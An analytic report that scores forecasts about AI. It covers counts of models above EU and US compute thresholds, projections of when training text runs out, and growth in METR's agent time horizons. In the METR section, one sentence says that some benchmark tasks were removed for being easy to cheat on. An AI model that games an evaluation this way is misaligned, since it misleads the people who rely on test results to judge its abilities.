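Some of the 33 might not count under the Act for other reasons. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, so it was not yet on the market. Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 make videos, and it is debatable whether they can perform the wide range of tasks the Act requires of a general-purpose model.

The count could also be higher, because Epoch AI can't confidently rule out another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold. Including all of them would give 55. The EU count in mid-2025 was therefore probably close to 33, but the evidence is compatible with anything from the low twenties to 55.

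### Working out compute from test scores

Seven of the compute estimates on the list, including those for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, come mainly from test results. Epoch AI made them by fitting S-shaped curves to the scores of models with known compute, as it did for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It uses only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because less efficient models needed more compute for the same score and would make the estimates too high. It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, which raise their scores by using extra compute while answering.

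In Epoch AI's test on models with known compute, the average error of 2.2x had a 90% range from 1.1x to 5.0x. For a regulator, though, it matters more whether the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold:

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
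| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

For the last three rows, Epoch AI hid the true compute of the whole Llama 3 family at once, which is a harder test. Both errors put a model above the threshold when its true compute was below it but within a factor of 1.6. There are too few cases to say how often this happens, but they suggest that the method is more likely to wrongly add models to the list than to miss them.

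The list can also underestimate compute. It uses test scores to put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the US threshold, but Epoch AI's view of the model's training cost implies nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times as much. One possible reason is that the S-shaped curve flattens near the top, where models get most questions right and a large difference in compute makes only a small difference to the score. If this is the cause, estimates from test scores will tend to underestimate the compute of the largest models, which are the ones nearest to 10^26 FLOP.

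### Scoring the forecasts

By the end of 2025, some public evidence suggested that four models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. The evidence for Opus 4 is weak, since Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates for 2026 add Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud and GPT-6, for a total of seven if Spud and GPT-6 came from separate training runs. The log scores below are negative when the forecast was higher than the known count.

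| Epoch AI forecast | Projected | Known | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, start of 2026 | 10 | 4 | −0.40 |
| Conservative, start of 2027 | 10 | 7 | −0.15 |
| Median, start of 2027 | 30 | 7 | −0.63 |
| Aggressive, start of 2027 | 80 | 7 | −1.06 |

These scores measure how far the public record falls short of the forecast, and part of the shortfall is certainly due to missing data. In Costa's audit of public records, none of the closed models from 2026 had a compute figure. GPT-5 and some of the eight models without a figure on Epoch AI's list could also be above 10^26 FLOP.

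Companies had enough hardware to train many more models at this scale. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for about 220 such runs a year if it had used them for nothing else. At the rate estimated for Grok 4's training, each run would cost about $100 million, which a dozen or more companies could afford. The true count therefore depends mainly on how many models companies chose to train at this scale. They have a good reason to train few, because they can turn one pretrained model into several products.

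The conservative forecast of 10 models by the start of 2027 is very likely to be met, since it would require only three undisclosed models beyond the seven known ones. The median forecast of 23 is possible but unconfirmed, because no public evidence supports it. The aggressive forecast of 80 looks too high. It would require more than ten times the known number, and the leading developers would have had to train new models from scratch far more often than their releases suggest.

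The April 2025 forecast runs to the end of 2028, so we can only check whether it is on course. Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 4 to 33 in the 18 months to mid-2025, or about 19 models a year. At that pace, the count would reach about 101 by the end of 2028, just below the forecast range of 103 to 306. Including all 22 uncertain models would raise it to 123. The lower part of the range looks easy to reach, but reaching the top would require an average of nearly 80 new models a year.

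### Why there is no official count

The Commission should have the best figures, because providers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). The Commission appears not to have published this list as of early December 2026.

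The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish the full list. That figure is not a count of companies above the threshold, because the office can also send requests to providers of smaller general-purpose models.

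The US federal rules did not last long enough to produce a count. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its reporting rule. In May 2025 the department announced that it would also withdraw the AI Diffusion Framework. Under the reporting rule, companies' answers would have been confidential, although the department could have published a total. California's law may still make a count possible. Its main disclosure duties apply when a developer deploys a model, so outsiders could in principle count the disclosures.

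Counts would differ even if every developer published its figures, because the rules for what counts as one model differ. In its forecast, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But its list of 33 includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, although OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model like GPT-4o. Under the forecast's rule, some of these would count as one model, and the list would be shorter.

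EU guidelines treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, that is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. When post-training took about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, almost no modified model came close to this threshold. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, a company could release several versions of one pretrained model that each count as a new model.

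Cumulative compute is also hard to define. Developers often use one model to write training text for another. Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute because it doesn't directly update the new model's parameters, but the Act's explanatory text lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. A developer might also combine ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one. Adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, enough to reach the US threshold, while counting only the largest component gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues prefer the second method because it is more practical, but they acknowledge that a company could use it to hide compute.

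Once the definition is settled, developers can measure their own compute quite accurately. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula of six times parameters times tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI notes in its guide to the data that a developer may disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. "Months" could mean two or six, and that difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of three.

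### Thresholds that move with the largest run

If a fixed threshold captures more models every year, legislators could instead define it relative to the largest training run. Erben and colleagues suggest covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In the April 2025 forecast, this rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That number hardly grows over the period and stays within the range of 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues considered useful.

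Epoch AI's forecast implies fewer. It projects 11 models near the largest run in 2030, after growth of 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026. Epoch's data give a similar result. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only seven models with a published compute estimate met it in mid-2025: Grok 4, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

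The weakness of this rule is that one company can move the threshold for everyone. Until February 2025, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's current one. Grok 3 would then have raised it ninefold in a day, to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it, although their capabilities had not changed. Tying the threshold to the overall growth trend of the leading models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would avoid such jumps. They also propose that regulators review it twice a year.

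Better training methods are a further problem because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. According to Epoch AI, estimates of this gain range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. At 3x a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of late 2023. A threshold that keeps rising would exempt such a model, even though the model would easily outperform those the EU legislators had in mind. The threshold should fall over time if the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of capability, but rise if the aim is to give a small office a manageable number of models to examine. Erben and colleagues say that the EU has to choose between these aims, and that the choice depends partly on how many models the AI Office can assess.

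A relative threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run. Public evidence for 2026 puts it between 5 × 10^26 and about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold, at one tenth of that, could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^26. The forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 would put the threshold at 1.3 × 10^26, close to the fixed threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend for now. A regulator could require companies to report their figures, but it would then have to publish the threshold, and anyone could multiply that by ten to learn how much compute the leading company had used.

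## Did developers run out of text to train on?

As far as public records show, developers had not run out of text by December 2026. The largest training set that any developer has disclosed contains 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the usable public text that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026, which was too early. Its 2024 revision puts the date between 2026 and 2032, so nobody can judge its accuracy yet. But the 36-trillion-token set dates from April 2025, and no developer has disclosed a larger one since. This could be because good text is getting scarce or because the companies with the biggest models no longer publish such figures.

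### How the forecast works

The forecast extends two lines, the stock of public human-written text and the size of the largest training set. Data exhaustion comes where they meet. If we ignore the slow growth of the stock, the time left is

years left = ln(stock ÷ largest training set) ÷ ln(yearly growth of training sets)

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If the stock of text is 300 trillion tokens and training datasets grow 2.5x a year, text would last another 3.3 years, until mid-2027. A stock ten times larger would add only 2.5 years, so forecasters can be very unsure how much text exists and still predict when it will run out to within a few years. The estimate also depends heavily on the growth rate. At 1.7x a year, the same 300 trillion tokens would last 5.6 years.

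In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected the growth of training sets in two ways. They extended the past trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months. They also calculated how much text developers would want as computing power grew. According to the scaling laws they used, the best dataset size rises with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text.

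The researchers estimated the stock of text by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online and by the amount an average user writes. The growth pattern this implies fitted the history of Reddit posts better than a simple exponential or S-curve did. They made other estimates from popular platforms, indexed websites, recorded speech and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The central estimates ranged from about 10^14 words to more than 10^17, and the researchers trusted the highest ones least.

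Most of that text is low-quality, so they estimated the high-quality text separately. They estimated that there were 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words in digitised books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in scientific papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public code. They assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, with most of the rest coming from filtered web pages. That gave a total of 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion). A token is about 0.8 English words, so 9 trillion words is roughly 11 trillion tokens.

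If the past trend continued, training sets would reach that size in mid-2024, with a 90% interval ending in autumn 2025. The abstract gives the date as "likely before 2026", while the key takeaways give "between 2023 and 2027". The researchers expected developers to run out of low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

### What moved the date to 2028

Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of text was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it in about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

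Two findings had raised the estimate of how much usable text exists. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections of books and papers. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this raised the estimate fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. With training data growing 2.5x a year, the filtering result delays exhaustion by 1.8 years and the repetition result by 0.8 to 1.8 years. Together they explain most of the four-year shift.

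The 300 trillion figure is therefore an "effective" stock, which counts a good passage several times because a model can usefully train on it several times. Divided by the allowance for repetition, it comes to 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The date also depends on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. For a standard model, the best results for a given amount of compute come from about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combining this with the approximation that compute is six times parameters times tokens gives

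tokens ≈ √(compute ÷ 0.3)

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text was large enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028. The formula gives about 400 trillion tokens for such a run, reasonably close to their estimate of the stock.

Many developers use more text than this, or "overtrain" their models, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run afterwards. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about ten times the standard number of tokens per parameter. The forecast date moved up to 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, and to 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. Overtraining also helps explain why training sets grew so fast, since compute growing at 4x a year would by itself require only twice as much text each year.

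### What the official reports took from it

Both official projections about text, in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the January 2025 report, were that supplies might run short by 2030. That date is within the 2024 revision's window, though towards the later end.

The growth rates behind these projections are slightly inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues gave 2.5x a year in their key findings and "around 10x every three years" in the main text, which is 2.15x a year. The interim report also gives tenfold growth every three years, but its example, an increase from two billion tokens in 2017 to over three trillion in 2023, works out to 3.4x a year. For a developer starting from Llama 3's dataset, using 2.15x instead of 2.5x would put the projected exhaustion of text about eight months later, so this difference is minor compared with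 the uncertainty in the forecast.

The 2022 forecast was still in circulation in April 2024, although Epoch AI was already revising it. That month, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, companies could run out of text within months. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, expected public data to last another five or six years. The *AI Index* and Bengio's interim report, published in May, gave dates about six years apart, though both relied on work by Epoch AI, a small group.

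The old estimate of the stock lasted even longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and described training sets as approaching this limit. That figure is close to the 2022 estimate and a thirtieth of the 2024 one. Llama 3 had been trained on more than that almost two years earlier, so the figure, taken literally, would mean that developers had already run out. The report also cited forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in data.

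### The largest training sets

Epoch AI lists the training sets of hundreds of models up to August 2025. The table below combines its figures for some of the largest of these sets with figures for DeepSeek's 2026 model.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Share of the 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 0.37 trillion | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
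| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 6% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 10% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

From GPT-3 to Qwen3, the largest set grew 97-fold in just under five years, or 2.5x a year. That matches the official rate almost exactly. (Epoch AI counts in "datapoints", which for some older models may mean words. If GPT-3's figure is in words, the rate is 2.4x.)

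Growth in the disclosed figures stopped after spring 2025. When the January 2025 report came out, Qwen2.5 had the largest training set in the table, at 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3 followed that spring with 36 trillion, about two months ahead of the projected trend. Growth of 2.5x a year from Qwen2.5 would have reached about 136 trillion by December 2026, but the disclosed record is still 36 trillion. The projection was therefore too high by a factor of almost four, a log score of −0.58.

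Epoch AI's own estimate of growth in language datasets is higher, at 3.7x a year. Its data go back to 2010, when researchers trained language models on a few million words, so this rate is less informative about recent leading models. Extending it from Qwen3's training set gives about 290 trillion tokens by December 2026, almost the whole effective stock. Nobody has disclosed a training set close to that size.

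One possible exception is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI lists it at 150 trillion training tokens, but OpenAI did not publish that figure. Epoch AI probably calculated it from its estimate of the training compute, because dividing that estimate by six times the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion tokens. If so, the total could include text that the model generated during reinforcement learning, which makes it weak evidence that OpenAI had 150 trillion tokens of human-written text.

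The best public figures for 2026 come from DeepSeek, which reports training both of its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 32 trillion for the smaller Flash and 33 trillion for the larger Pro. It is unclear from these totals how much of the text was human-written, or whether DeepSeek counted repeated passages more than once.

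The companies with the largest training runs don't publish the size of their datasets, but we can estimate how much text they would want. For a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the forum estimate for Mythos and Spud, the standard formula gives 66 trillion tokens. Sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, do best with more text per active parameter. A different forum calculation accounts for this and gives 160 trillion tokens for a run of the same size, which is close to what the record would be by now if it had grown 2.5x a year. So the apparent halt in dataset growth may only reflect which companies still disclose the size of their datasets.

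### How developers stretched the supply

The simplest method is to reuse the same text. Bengio noted in the interim report that training on the data four times brings roughly the benefit of having four times as much data, and that further passes help less. A developer with 50 trillion good tokens can therefore train almost as if it had 200 trillion. But this fourfold gain is available only once, and it covers about 18 months of growth if training data grows 2.5x a year.

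Better filtering increases the supply too, by finding usable text in places developers used to ignore. According to Epoch AI, Common Crawl has hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times as many as the largest training sets. Filtering also makes each token more useful. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that this gain was large, at least for small models.

Developers also have AI models write new training text, known as synthetic data. Meta made substantial use of it for Llama 3, according to Bengio and colleagues. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. In medical research, checking one answer may take months of experiments. Without good checks, errors can build up as each generation of models is trained on the previous one's output, a problem called model collapse. Mixing in human-written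 text and having a model rate the quality of each passage may reduce the risk.

More recent work has tried to make synthetic text varied enough to replace some human text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called SynthLLM that extracts high-level concepts from source documents and recombines them into new material. Models of different sizes improved predictably as they were trained on more of this material. That is encouraging, because one worry about synthetic data is that its benefits fade quickly as developers add more. But SynthLLM still needs source documents, so it extends the supply of human text without replacing it.

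Developers are much warier of machine-written text that they didn't generate themselves. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced or generated from templates for V4. As such pages make up more of the web, its total size becomes a worse guide to how much human writing it contains.

Developers can also train on text that isn't freely available online. DeepSeek says it used licensed data from third parties as well as public data, but doesn't say how much was licensed. Private messages would add a huge amount of text, but Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use them at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies control the platforms. Courts could shrink the supply by deciding that copyright law bars companies from training on some of the text they already have.

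In theory, images, audio and video would add the most data. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens for all usable data, text included. If developers could use all of it as easily as text, and datasets kept growing 2.5x a year, the extra data would delay exhaustion by four months at the low end of the estimate and 4.6 years at the high end. A language model learns less from a frame of video than from a paragraph of text, so the actual delay would probably be shorter.

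Finally, the shift to post-training reduced the need for new text, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from attempts it generates itself. Developers can therefore use far more compute without collecting another trillion words.

### Was the forecast wrong?

The 2022 forecast was right about how much text developers would soon be using, but wrong about when they would run out, because they found more than Villalobos and colleagues had estimated existed. Llama 3, released in April 2024, within months of the forecast's central date, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 12 trillion words, more than the 9 trillion estimated for the entire high-quality stock. A year later, Qwen3's training set exceeded even the top of the estimated range.

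The condition "if current trends continue" does not excuse this forecast, because growth did continue, and faster than the researchers had measured. In Howerton and Lessler's terms for conditional projections, the error was in the model, not the scenario. The researchers' estimate of the stock of text was too low, mostly because they had underrated ordinary web pages. The prediction that high-quality text would run out in mid-2024 was at least 29 months too early, or at least 11 months if we use the looser "before 2026".

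Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 paper that someone might find better ways to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources. They also listed synthetic data and gains in data efficiency among the paper's limitations. But they did not widen their 90% interval, which covered only about two years, to account for these possibilities. A reader who saw the date without the list of limitations would have thought it far more certain than it was.

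The leading developers have probably used most of the books and papers they could get, so the forecast may have come true in a narrower sense, but the 2022 estimate also included filtered web text. The researchers also warned that a shortage might slow AI progress, and any such slowdown is hard to find in 2024 or 2025. Training runs did grow more slowly than expected for a while, mainly because of a chip shortage and the low cost of post-training.

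The 2024 revision is harder to judge because its forecast window has only just opened. If disclosed training sets stopped growing because good text was running short, the revision would look roughly right, or even a little late. Villalobos and colleagues had predicted in 2022 that growth would slow as datasets neared the size of the stock of available text.

DeepSeek's models offer some evidence for this. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion, yet DeepSeek trained them on almost the same amount of text. A developer with unlimited text would normally train the larger model on more. The similar totals suggest that DeepSeek had assembled about 32 trillion tokens it considered good enough and used them for both models.

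V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens for each active parameter. The standard ratio is 20, and even the forum calculation, which allows for sparse models, gives 240 as the best ratio for a model of this type. With more chips, DeepSeek could have trained a much larger model on the same text, so a lack of text did not limit it. The same is true of Qwen3, which had more than 1,600 tokens per active parameter. On balance, these models are poor evidence of a shortage. The companies with the most compute would run short first, and they publish the least.

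### Could a shortage still come?

Experts still disagree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the optimistic case, based on the Epoch AI study that also supported the official compute projections. On this view, data won't be the main limit on a 2030 training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, because online text keeps growing and there is so much other material. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves the question open. It lists the "data wall", a lack of good data, as a possible bottleneck, and synthetic data, simulations and self-play (in which a model learns by competing against itself) as ways around it. The shortage could become a serious obstacle or may not slow progress in the coming years, depending on how well those methods work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still gives 2028 as the median estimate of when developers will use up the stock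 of text.

The compute projections lead to about the same date. If the largest training run grew 4x a year from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in spring 2026, it would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected a standard model trained with that much compute to need the whole stock of text.

The forum calculation gives a more detailed picture of what might happen then. It assumes that developers have 200 trillion tokens of different data, perhaps half of it text, and that their models become sparser as hardware improves:

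| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Tokens wanted ÷ 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 160 trillion | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 350 trillion | 1.75 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 900 trillion | 4.5 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3,000 trillion | 15 |

On these assumptions, developers still have enough data this year but face a 4.5-fold shortfall in 2028. Much of the shortfall comes from the assumption about sparse models. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 260 trillion tokens, only 1.3 times the supply. A developer short of data could therefore choose a less sparse model, but would lose some of the efficiency of sparse models.

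Repetition would also cover much of the gap. If four passes over the same data are worth nearly as much as four times the data, 200 trillion tokens would be worth almost 800 trillion, close to the 900 trillion that the 2028 model would ideally use. The forum writer suggests that developers compromise by making the model 2.1 times larger than they otherwise would and training it for 2.1 passes. By 2031, the same approach would require almost four passes and a model four times larger than ideal, so further repetition would add little.

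Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could keep improving models by making them larger on a fixed stock of text, with gains equal to those from up to 100 times more compute used optimally, before improvement levelled off. They also thought developers would probably overcome the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token. Leading companies had spent far more on computing than on data, so they could afford to invest much more in these efforts.

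## Did AI agents take on longer tasks as fast as projected?

On METR's tests, the length of tasks that agents could complete grew much faster than projected. Official documents relied on a trend in which this length, called the time horizon, doubled every seven months. From February 2025 to early 2026, the longest horizon doubled every three to four months, and by the end of that period it was almost four times as long as the trend projected. But METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that agents reliably complete only much shorter tasks in everyday work there.

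### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three collections. The first has 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds each, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The second has 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) or speeding up a trading tool with custom code for graphics chips (eight hours). The third has seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.

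METR hired professionals with about five years of experience, on average, and timed them on most of these tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

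chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly half. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, for example, succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that if horizons double every seven months, agents need about 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of the same length.

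A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

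### The seven-month trend

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes in the published analysis. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and found that they doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported 212 days. Both figures round to seven months, or growth of 3.3x a year. The 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate.

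Part of the improvement came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31, it had kept repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in 2 of 32 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which most often failed by giving up too early.

Kwa and colleagues also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. o3's horizon was clearly above the long-run trend, and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months. They had little confidence in the faster rate because only seven leading models came from 2024 and early 2025. In their forecast, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029 at seven months per doubling, but probably in 2027, and possibly in late 2026, at the faster rate.

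### What the official texts took from METR

Most official statements about time horizons describe what agents could already do. The October 2025 Key Update accurately reported a 50% time horizon of over two hours, which matches the figure METR had published for GPT-5 in August.

The February 2026 edition of the Report still gave almost the same figure, although on 19 December 2025 METR had published a horizon of almost five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Report's figure was therefore too low by a factor of about two when it came out, probably because the experts had finished that part of the text before the new result appeared. Slow publishing will produce errors like this whenever the quantity being reported doubles several times a year.

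Bengio and colleagues also stated that agents could complete tasks of about half an hour with an 80% success rate, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most 7.6 months and fits the seven-month trend well.

The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of eight months, which also describes past results, is equivalent to growth of 2.8x a year. A prediction of METR's 2026 results based on it would have been even less accurate than a prediction based on a seven-month doubling time.

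Only the February 2026 edition extended METR's trend to future dates. We can't check its projections for 2027 and 2030 yet, but they rely on a seven-month doubling time from March 2025, which we can test on models released since then.

### Scoring the trend

A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks in the test, so a fair comparison uses the same version of the test for the starting model and later ones. The figures below come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January. On this version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes.

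After nine months, the seven-month trend predicts

60 minutes × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes

The measured horizon was 2.2 times as long as projected. It grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, which is log2(320/60) ≈ 2.4 doublings, or about one every 3.7 months.

The next table does the same for two models from 2026. It also includes the faster rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024.

| Model | Date | METR's estimate | Predicted, doubling every 7 months | Predicted, doubling every 4.7 months | Log score for 7 months | Doubling time that fits |
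|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.8 hours | +0.34 | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.4 hours | +0.59 | 3.2 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 4.2 hours | 8.5 hours | At least +0.58 | At most 3.6 months |

For Mythos Preview, the date is the day METR published its result, which gives the trend slightly more time than it should have. Mythos Preview was the last model METR had added to its chart by the summer.

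The projections were too slow for every model in the table, even at the faster rate. The errors are large in calendar time too. On the seven-month trend, agents would have reached a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 did.

METR lowered its figure for Opus 4.5 slightly in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The mistake had made the curves too shallow and inflated the strongest models' horizons by up to a quarter. The corrected figure is 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives a doubling time of 3.9 months. The figures for the two later models already reflect the correction.

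The choice of starting model matters more than the correction. METR gives o3 a horizon of 121 minutes in version 1.1. The doubling time is just over five months from o3 to Opus 4.5, and just under four months from o3 to Opus 4.6. Progress was uneven, and a measurement from April to November 2025 would have shown a much smaller departure from the official trend.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the new tasks?

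METR changed its test just as progress seemed to accelerate, so the new tasks might explain part of the acceleration. For version 1.1, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total to 228, and it revised 53. Most of the tasks it revised or removed were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute.

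The new version left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent progress look faster:

| Period | Doubling time, old version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row stayed the same partly because METR kept the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The second and third rows changed because horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5.

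Costa measured this stretching directly by comparing the old and new horizons of seven systems on a logarithmic scale. The slope of new horizons against old was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old test corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new tasks had changed every horizon by the same percentage. Leaving out any one system gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by Costa's slope gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported.

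Seven systems are too few to measure the slope precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

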